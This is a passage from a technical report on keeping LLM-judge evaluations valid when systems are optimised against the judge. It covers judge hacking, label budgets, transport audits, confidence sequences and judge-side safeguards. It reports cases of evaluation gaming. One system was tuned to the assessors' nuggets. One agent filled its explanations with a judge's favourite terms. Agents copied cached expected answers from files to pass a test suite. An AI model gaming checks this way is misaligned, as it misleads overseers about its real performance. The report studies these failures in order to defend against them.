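- **The evaluation method.** Crucible scored 16% to 100% higher, in relative terms, than GINGER, a similar system whose designers had a different evaluation in mind. The two systems also differ in other ways, so knowledge of the method may explain only part of this gap.
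- **The judge's prompts.** Crucible ran the judge's own citation check on its sentences and dropped those that failed, which raised the citation score by 18% to 20%. Adding a similar check for nuggets raised the number of nuggets per sentence by 11% to 140%, depending on the length of the report. It usually lowered the share of all nuggets covered, because it removed sentences.
- **The nuggets themselves.** Giving Crucible the assessors' list instead of its own raised the share of nuggets covered by 44% to 59%. With the prompts as well, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure.

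The third case differs from judge hacking. The researchers inspected the reports and found that the sentences did cover the nuggets, so human labels on nugget coverage might well have confirmed the high scores. But the list of nuggets is only a sample of what a reader might want to know. Once the system has the list, its coverage of those facts no longer indicates how well it covers the rest. Correcting for the judge's errors can't fix this problem, which also arises when a system is trained on the prompts that people later label.

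This can happen without anyone leaking the list. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible guessed one of the assessors' questions, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff. Such guesses probably succeed more often when a language model drafts the official nuggets and people only filter them.

The study has little evidence on whether people would prefer the optimised reports. Its authors compared two reports on one topic, one from the basic system and one produced using both the prompts and the nuggets, and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. One author found the filtered report's citations more trustworthy.

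In one TREC 2025 track, Auto-ARGUE's procedure scored citations, and Crucible raised its score from 0.83 to 0.99 by filtering its citations. The variants scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, people checked the citations, and their scores for different variants ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks had different tasks and measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the human scores still distinguished between variants, while the judge's scores practically did not.

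Zheng, Pang and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case in 2024. Their program gave the same reply to every prompt, yet reached a high win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat leaderboard that uses an automatic judge.

### Why a validation can expire

Organisers of shared tasks often validate a judge on the submitted systems and then offer it for future ones. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) does this for a TREC track on the trustworthiness of news. Its judge ranked the submitted systems much as people did, and the paper concludes that the judge can score future systems consistently with the official human leaderboard.

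Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that this inference fails because the validation itself changes which systems people build. The argument goes as follows:

1. Researchers find that a judge agrees with people on the systems that exist at the time, few of which use such a judge as a component.
2. Builders discover that adding the judge to their systems, as a reranker or a source of training data, improves them.
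3. As more of them do this, the systems under evaluation come to share the judge's errors.
4. The judge's scores then partly measure how well a system reproduces the judge's preferences. Worse systems can rise to the top, and researchers and companies may adopt them.

Dietz emphasises that the improvements in the second step are often real, citing the reranked 2024 submissions and similar results for a judge that grades passages on several criteria. This makes the problem hard to avoid, because builders have a good reason to adopt the judge even if they don't care about the leaderboard.

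Dietz also hypothesises a second mechanism that doesn't depend on shared components. A judge can only reward qualities it can detect, so as systems get better at everything it checks, their scores bunch together near the top, even if people can still tell the systems apart. Dietz suggests testing how well judges separate good systems from the very best.

In this report's terms, Dietz argues that transport gets worse over time. The paper has no new data, and its main evidence is the reranking simulation, which assumes that every team adopts the same judge. In 2024, few submitted systems used methods from automatic evaluation. How quickly agreement declines in practice is therefore an open question, and only repeated human assessment of new submissions could answer it.

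Dietz also argues that builders can add any safeguard in the judge, such as an ensemble of models, to their systems too, but can't embed human judgement in the same way. Builders do routinely embed past judgements by training reward models on old human labels, but they can't embed the verdicts that fresh labels provide on outputs that don't exist yet. *DoGMaTiQ* gives some reason for optimism about judges, reporting that grounding the nuggets in documents and using a different model family protected its evaluation against Crucible, though no system had yet optimised against that defence.

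### One labelled set for nine systems

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation tool for RAG systems, relies on transport from the start. It uses a language model to generate questions and answers from a collection of documents, including deliberately wrong ones, and trains three small judges on them. One checks whether the retrieved passage is relevant, another whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and the third whether the answer addresses the question. ARES then applies prediction-powered inference with at least 150 human-labelled examples.

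ARES takes its labelled examples from the same subject area as the evaluation, but not from each system's outputs. A single set corrects the scores of all the systems, which accounts for most of the reduction in labelling. In the main experiment, ARES used 300 labels for nine systems, whereas labelling 150 outputs from each system would have taken 1,350.

The difference correction is valid with a shared set only if the judge's average residual is the same for every system. The nine systems were a weak test of this condition because they were artificial. Saad-Falcon and colleagues made them by mixing correct examples from standard datasets with randomly chosen wrong passages and answers, in proportions that gave true scores from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. All nine therefore made the same kinds of mistakes, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity differed between them only by chance.

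Even then, the average residual changes with the share of right answers. Suppose 80% of the answers in the labelled set are right and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80, so Youden's index is 0.60. A system with a true score of 0.70 would get a corrected score of 0.74, and one with a true score of 0.90 would get 0.86. The order is right, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, in proportion to Youden's index.

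If ARES applies the correction in its basic form, the shared set can't improve the ranking either, because the correction adds the same constant to every system's score. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the correction improved the ranking on every dataset, typically by about 0.05 in τ. With nine systems, that amounts to one or two pairs changing order. The improvement must have come from something other than a shared constant, perhaps from differences between random samples.

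A test of ARES on real systems is better evidence. The systems were three retrieval methods combined with three language models, plus an older RAG system from Facebook. Across three datasets, τ averaged 0.91 for passage relevance and 0.97 for answer relevance, and the intervals contained the true score more than 95% of the time. One labelled set can therefore work for a group of ordinary systems. But none of these systems had trained on the ARES judges, and one that had would probably have a different average residual from the rest.

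The researchers also used the human labels to decide when to stop training each judge. After each pass through the training data, they measured the judge's error on the labelled set, and they stopped when it no longer improved. The resulting bias is probably small because they were choosing among only a few stages of training, but a separate set of labels would have avoided it.

### Failures in production

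Company reports show aspects of optimisation that benchmarks can't, but they are hard to generalise from. One well-documented failure shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are, because companies choose what to publish and unnoticed errors go unreported. Usually several things also changed at once, so the causes are uncertain. When a company reports a success, readers don't know how many similar attempts failed.

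Wahi's field report covers several months of automatic prompt optimisation for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. In one loop, an optimiser rewrote the instructions for a judge that rated software directories from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. With the resulting instructions, the judge's ratings exactly matched the reference scores for 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

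The 54 directories include the 15 used to tune the judge. The judge matched the labels for 28 directories overall, including 12 of the 15 in the tuning set (80%) but only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. Wahi attributes it to overfitting, which is plausible because the optimiser had adapted the judge to those 15 labels.

But the reference scores also came from different sources. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, and a language model scored the other 39 after Wahi's team tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from errors by the reference model rather than the judge. Having engineers score a random sample of the 39 would distinguish the two explanations. In either case, the 15 labels would be a poor basis for correcting the judge, because they were already used to tune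 it.

Other incidents involved systems optimised against a judge or a set of reference answers. Fresh human labels would have helped with only some of them:

- The agent that filled its explanations with the judge's favourite terms raised its reasoning score from 23.1% to 80.0%. People reading a random sample of the explanations could have corrected this score.
- Agents with access to files found cached results from earlier runs and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in a contract suite, but only 68.1% in a clean environment. Human labels would have confirmed the perfect score, because the copied answers were correct. The outputs just didn't represent what the agent could do without the files.
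- A software error turned some reviewers' decisions into their opposites. An agent that correctly reported missing tax clauses then appeared to be wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from its prompt. A correction based on the same corrupted labels would have repeated the error.

A fourth case shows why a rule for unreadable verdicts matters. The optimiser replaced a judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning scores. The software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for each missing score. Because many human scores were near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the broken prompt as the best.

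Wahi noticed the copied answers only because the agents gave a mistaken reference answer in one test case, which they would not have reached without copying. In a suite without such a case, similar copying might have looked like excellent performance. The suites had between 9 and 100 cases, most results come from single runs, and all the models belonged to one family. Wahi also warns that the list does not show how often these failures occur, because the team recorded them while doing other work.

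### A production test with 100 labels

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026), a study at Amazon, is the nearest thing to a field test of a correction with human labels. It concerns a shopping app in India, where many customers type search queries with Hindi words in Latin letters or mix Hindi with English. The team wanted to rewrite these queries with Claude 3 Sonnet before searching. Version T1 translated them and fixed mistakes. Version T2 also preserved Indian product terms such as "kurti" and added some rule-based corrections. The control left queries unchanged.

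The judge was also Claude 3 Sonnet, so it was related to the system under evaluation, although nobody had optimised the rewriting against its scores. Experts spent two hours labelling search results for 100 queries, and the judge scored results for another 8,400. The human scores differ between the three versions, which suggests that people gave fresh labels to each version's own results.

In a later, separate randomised experiment with customers, T1 raised daily sales by 4.07% and T2 by 1.74% compared with the control. Divekar says this confirmed that the method had identified the best of three variants from 100 human labels.

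The published estimates support a weaker conclusion. The paper measures the share of relevant products among the top one, two and four results, counting partial matches as either irrelevant (strict) or relevant (loose). The table gives T1's lead over T2 in percentage points, with negative numbers where T2 was ahead.

| Measure | Human labels alone | Judge alone | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
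| Strict, top 1 | +2.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Strict, top 2 | +1.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Strict, top 4 | +2.1 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Loose, top 1 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Loose, top 2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Loose, top 4 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The corrected estimates favour T1 on three measures and T2 on the other three. The human labels alone favour T1 on all six, and the judge alone favours T2 on all six. The paper gives no confidence intervals. With 100 labelled queries, a two-point lead in the top result amounts to about two queries. Divekar and Majumder mention in their list of lessons that T2 had at first appeared superior in offline analysis. The correction therefore didn't clearly identify the winner, though it moved the estimates away from the judge's preference for T2.

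All three methods put both new versions ahead of the control, as did the sales experiment. The team could have learned from the judge's raw scores that rewriting queries was worthwhile. Choosing at random would also pick the best of three versions a third of the time, so one success is little evidence that the correction works.

Sales are also an imperfect check on relevance. Customers respond to prices, pictures and delivery times, so T1 might have sold more for reasons that the relevance labels don't measure. The experiment is good evidence that T1 was the better business choice, but not that the corrected relevance scores were accurate. The team could have checked the scores by having people label a much larger random sample of each version's results.

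## Procedures for keeping a correction valid as the system changes

A developer who keeps optimising a system needs new human labels for every version whose score they report. They have to decide when to collect the labels, how many to collect, and which outputs to label.

### The order of work

A valid evaluation of one version can follow these steps:

1. Freeze the system and the judge, including model versions, prompts, sampling settings, the number of candidates in best-of-n and the acceptance threshold.
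2. Draw new prompts at random from the intended use, run the system on them, and have the judge score every output.
3. Choose outputs for labelling at random, and record each output's chance of selection.
4. Have people label the chosen outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts.
5. Compute the corrected estimate and its interval with a formula chosen beforehand.
6. Retire the labels. They can go into training data, the judge's prompt or the sampling plan for the next round, but not into another reported score.

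The prompts need to be retired along with the labels, because a system trained on them answers them differently from other prompts. Developers often skip the last step. Arawjo notes that tools for building judges rarely separate the data used to align a judge from the data used to validate it.

Step 4 also has a drawback. The essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* notes that people are inconsistent when they grade long answers without help. But this inconsistency mostly widens the interval, rather than biasing the estimate as anchoring does.

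### Dividing a label budget

Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 labels and expects ten rounds of optimisation before the final evaluation. The table shows some ways to divide the labels. The second column gives the size of error in an old correction that one round's labels would detect four times in five, assuming a residual variance of 0.25. The last column uses the tuned correction on the optimised system from the worked example.

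| Labels in each of ten rounds | Error that one round would detect | Labels for the final estimate | Final 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28 points | 750 | ±3.3 points |
| 50 | 20 points | 500 | ±4.0 points |
| 75 | 16 points | 250 | ±5.7 points |
| 90 | 15 points | 100 | ±9.0 points |

Going from 50 to 90 labels per development round makes each round only slightly more sensitive but more than doubles the final estimate's margin of error. Small rounds are therefore usually enough. They are used to detect gross failures of the judge and help choose between versions, and their errors don't carry over into the final estimate.

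Comparing two versions in a development round takes fewer human labels if both versions answer the same prompts. In the formula for paired designs from Chen and colleagues' work on power analysis, the saving depends on the correlation between the labels on the two sets of answers. If that correlation is 0.5, a comparison without judge scores needs half as many labels as one that uses separate prompts for each version.

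If the developer resumes optimising after a disappointing final score, the final evaluation becomes another development round. The next version then needs new labels, so it is sensible to reserve some of the budget for them.

The developer also has to divide money between labels and judge scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* derives a square-root rule for this. For the basic difference correction it takes the form

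labels / judged outputs = √(residual variance / variance of judge scores × cost of a judge score / cost of a label)

In the optimised example, the two variances are 0.248 and 0.1275. If a label costs 200 times as much as a judge score, the best ratio is about one label for every ten judged outputs, which puts 95% of the budget into labels.

### How much a transport audit can detect

Landesberg and Narayan propose a cheaper routine for new versions, which they call a transport audit. The developer applies their mean-transport test to a small random sample of the new system's outputs, using scores calibrated on old labels. If the system passes, the developer reuses the old calibration; otherwise, the developer recalibrates or declines to report a score.

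What such a test can detect depends on the number of labels. For a 5% two-sided test with 80% power, the standard planning formula is

labels needed = (1.96 + 0.842)² × residual variance / shift²

The table uses a residual variance of 0.25, close to the value in the optimised example. Its last column shows how precise an estimate of the shift the same labels would give.

| Shift to detect | Fresh labels needed | 95% margin from those labels |
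|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 785 | ±0.035 |
| 0.10 | 196 | ±0.07 |
| 0.25 | 31 | ±0.18 |

A small audit can catch large failures. In the worked example, the old difference correction is 23 points too high for the optimised system, and an audit of 37 labels would detect this error four times in five. The smallest such error among Wang's training runs was 11 points, and detecting it just as reliably would take about 160 labels.

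With 50 labels, the fewest that Landesberg and Narayan recommend, a system whose calibrated score is 10 points too high passes 71% of the time. In their benchmark, they also divided the 5% error rate among four systems to limit false alarms, which would raise the same system's chance of passing to 86%.

### Pass, then reuse

A developer who follows the rule "pass, then reuse the old calibration" takes a failure to detect a shift as evidence that there is none. Suppose again that the calibrated score is 10 points too high and the audit has 50 labels. If the system passes, the developer reports that score with an interval that assumes no shift. If it fails, the sample has probably exaggerated the problem, because only large average residuals fail the test. The average residual in failed audits is about −0.18, so a developer who corrects by that amount reports a score about 8 points too low.

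Because the audit's labels are fresh, a simpler option is to add their average residual to the calibrated score, whatever the test result. This is the difference correction with the calibrated score in place of the judge's, and it is unbiased. The old labels still help, because a well-fitted calibration reduces the variance of the residuals. Landesberg and Narayan mention this remedy for systems that fail the test, but they prefer recalibration because adding a constant fixes only the average. That is enough for a developer who wants to report an average.

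With 50 labels the resulting margin is about ±14 points. A reused calibration gives a narrower interval, but that interval depends on an assumption that 50 labels can't check. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, passing a system only if the labels show that the shift is small. If the true shift is zero, such a test needs about 214 labels for an 80% chance of establishing that the shift is under 10 points, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed either.

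Labelling some of a new agent's attempts can reduce error more than collecting more old labels. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated agents whose judge made different errors on different kinds of task attempt. They sorted the attempts into 48 types and estimated the judge's error rates separately for each type that had enough old labels. Increasing the old labels from 600 to 4,800 reduced the average error from 0.188 to 0.077. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's attempts kept the error at about 0.02.

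The audit makes more sense when there are many systems to compare. Estimating the scores of 40 systems with 785 labels each would take 31,400 labels. Auditing each with 31 labels would take 1,240 and would reveal most errors of 25 points or more. The developer could then examine the failures, drop the weakest systems, and use the remaining labels on a few finalists. A ranking can also stay correct despite errors that would make a reported score unusable, as it did for the deliberately unhelpful system in Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark.

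They estimate that audits initially add 10–20% to the cost of an evaluation. But GPT-5 supplied their labels, and human labels cost far more. Auditing four systems with 50 labels each would also nearly double the 250 labels in their cheapest design.

### Spending labels where errors are likely

Judge scores can also help choose which outputs people label. In the simplest design, the outputs are sorted by judge score into ten groups, called strata, and people label the same fraction of each, chosen at random. The estimate is the mean of the strata's average human labels, weighted by stratum size. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. With the same number of labels, sampling without score strata gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and nearly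 three times as high for some question-answering systems.

After this stratification, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. Stratifying and correcting use much of the same information, so a team that does one gains little from adding the other.

Taking a larger fraction from some strata can help more, but it is riskier. In theory, each stratum's share of the labels should be proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its human labels. That standard deviation is unknown beforehand, so Liu and colleagues estimated it from the judge's confidence. This halved the mean squared error for one system but raised it by 72% for another. In the second case, the judge's top scores were close to 1, so the estimated standard deviation for the top stratum was small. The rule therefore cut that stratum from 25 labels to 5, although people accepted only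 77% of its outputs.

The two systems whose error rose most, by 72% and 51%, were both rerankers, and no other system's error rose by more than 10%. They appear, from their names, to be the reranked systems from *Attributed Question Answering* (2022), which used the judge, AutoAIS, to choose the passages they cited. Two systems are not many, but the result is expected, because selecting by the judge's score fills the top stratum with confident errors, and a rule based on the judge's confidence then assigns few human labels there.

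Labelling only doubtful outputs is the extreme form of this mistake. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tests a version of it, in which people label the texts the model is least confident about. Suppose that in the optimised example the judge has low confidence in 200 of the 1,000 outputs. These include all 30 right answers it rejected, but only 30 of the 280 wrong answers it accepted. Even if people label all 200, the two kinds of error cancel and the estimate stays at 0.85, although the true score is 0.60. The other 250 wrong answers can never be selected, so no weighting can account for them.

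Giving every output a known minimum chance of selection keeps the weighted correction unbiased, however badly the developer guesses where the errors are. The active sampling rule in *Large Language Model Hacking*, for example, mixes in 10% uniform sampling. The developer can then safely favour doubtful outputs, as well as topics or answer lengths for which the judge's acceptance rate has risen since the last version. If the rate has jumped on mathematics but not on history, the developer might label 30% of the mathematics answers and 10% of the history answers. The jump could reflect better answers or more convincing wrong ones, and the developer could use these labels to tell which.

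A developer can also use a first wave of labels to plan a second, but carelessly pooling the two causes bias because the first results influence how many labels each stratum gets. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary 95% intervals from pooled labels contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Ameur and colleagues avoid this bias by assigning each output to a wave before any labelling and weighting each label by its chance of selection in that wave. Planning helped little in their simulations, where the variance under uniform sampling was only about 8% higher than under the ideal allocation. Proportional sampling within score strata is therefore a good default, especially for an optimised system, whose judge is likely to be confidently wrong.

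### Monitoring with repeated looks

Teams often watch a corrected score as labels arrive and stop when the interval looks decisive. But an ordinary 95% interval is valid only when checked once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. Ameur and colleagues recomputed such intervals after every task for up to 3,000 tasks, and every interval contained the true score in only 54% of 200 simulated runs. With their alternative, a confidence sequence, every interval contained the true score in 99.5% of runs.

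A confidence sequence can be explained as a betting game. For each possible true score, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against that score each time a new output arrives. If the score is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The interval contains every score whose gambler currently has less than 20 dollars. Because the 5% covers the whole game, the developer can check the interval after every label and stop at any time. This method also needs each output to have a minimum chance of being selected for labelling, which limits how much the gambler can lose on a single label.

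A confidence sequence lets the team check results at any time, but it requires many more labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidence sequence with active sampling. On Chatbot Arena, this method needed about 870 labels for an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. A plain random sample with no judge gives a 95% interval of that width with at most about 385 labels, if the team fixes the number beforehand and checks the result only once. A confidence sequence is therefore worth the extra labels only if the team will act on intermediate results.

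The guarantee also requires that the system not change. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) tested confidence sequences for checking whether an update has made a model worse. Without drift, the sequences excluded the true value in one of 4,290 runs. They excluded a running average of the true value in 6.4% of runs with gradual drift and 15.9% of runs with sudden adversarial changes. Each new version therefore needs its own sequence.

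A team can't phase out human labels as evidence accumulates. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, with an imperfect judge, precision can't improve at the usual rate if the chance of human labelling shrinks to zero.

The judge can also change, for example when a provider updates the model behind it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, detects this with a fixed set of human-labelled items that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The items never change, so a shift in the gap between judge and human scores must come from the judge. The method identified a real version change in all 60 test runs. A common alternative, repeating a significance test on a rolling window, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

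Such a set can't detect judge hacking, because it contains none of the system's new outputs. Li's other monitor, which watches the system, takes a strong judge's scores as correct and raises an alarm when they fall. If the system learned to fool that judge, its scores would rise and neither monitor would raise an alarm.

### Safeguards on the judge's side

Developers can also try to make the judge harder to exploit, for example by using a second judge only for evaluation, never for training or selection. Zhou's experiments showed that errors learned against one judge partly carry over to others, so this reduces the problem without removing it. The second judge also loses its advantage once developers start choosing versions by its scores.

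Panels of judges have a similar limit. When Zhou rewarded a system with the lower of two judges' scores, the false-positive rate still rose from 0.32 to 0.54 in one training run and to 0.61 in another. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges wrongly reject correct answers to the same kind of question, the trained model learns to refuse those questions, and combining the judges into a jury does not remove the error.

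Varying the prompt can remove some known biases. For instance, judges often favour whichever answer they see first, and researchers can measure this preference by showing each pair in both orders. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this in *DIAL* with 21 judges and more than 410,000 judgments. Judges' preferences can still differ from people's after this adjustment, so *DIAL* also uses human comparisons.

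Human-written rubrics limit what the judge has to decide. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a prototype in which experts read outputs in random order, without system names, and mark the information that matters. A language model then helps word each point as a question and checks which outputs answer it. The experts form their opinions before they see any suggestions, which avoids anchoring, and anyone can trace a score to a specific point. But the judge can still misjudge whether an output answers a question, and a system that obtains the rubric can tailor its outputs to it, as Crucible did with the assessors' nuggets.

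Some experiments suggest that Dietz's objection, that builders can copy the judge's safeguards into their own systems, is too pessimistic about the short run. In Wang's experiments, larger judges held up better than smaller ones from the same family. Wang also cites Li and colleagues (2025), who studied short strings that flip a judge's verdict. A judge hardened against these strings no longer showed sudden rises in false positives during training. Zhou's most successful reward made the judge work out its own answer first, and it prevented inflated scores in all three training runs.

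These results come from short training runs on mathematics, mostly with small models, so they don't show that any safeguard would keep working under prolonged optimisation. Dietz's objection therefore holds against replacing fresh labels with a safeguard, but has less force against using both. When both are used, a working safeguard reduces the number of labels the developer needs for the same margin of error, while a failed one widens the interval without biasing the estimate.

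### What an evaluation report should disclose

The phrase "validated against human labels" can cover very different evidence. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) audited the records of a project that turns spoken care reports into structured notes. Of 47 test items with planted errors, only 22 had a usable final human review, and all 22 came from one batch. The project also had 75 human ratings of how realistic the spoken input was and 12 corrections to draft notes, but these were evidence about other questions, and a single total for human labels would have hidden that difference.

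For a corrected score, readers need to know:

- which version of the system produced the labelled outputs, and whether any optimisation took place afterwards
- how the evaluators chose those outputs, with the selection chances and the number of missing labels
- whether the annotators saw the judge's verdict or the system's name
- whether anyone had already used the prompts or labels for training, for tuning the judge or for choosing between versions, and how many versions they compared
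- whether the judge, or a related model, had served as a reward, filter, reranker or selection rule for the system
- the raw acceptance rate, the corrected estimate with its interval, and the formula.

A few sentences can cover most of this for the optimised system in the worked example: "Version 14 has a corrected score of 0.60 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.66). The judge accepted 85% of its answers, but we had trained the system against that judge. After freezing the version, we randomly sampled 200 of its answers to new prompts, and people labelled all of them without seeing the judge's verdicts."

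If the labels come from earlier versions, the report should name those versions and say that the result holds only if the judge's errors have stayed the same. It should also give the size and result of any transport audit, including the smallest shift the audit could reliably have detected. Dietz recommends a similar limit for leaderboards, treating a judge's validation as applying only to the datasets, human judgments and class of systems it covered.
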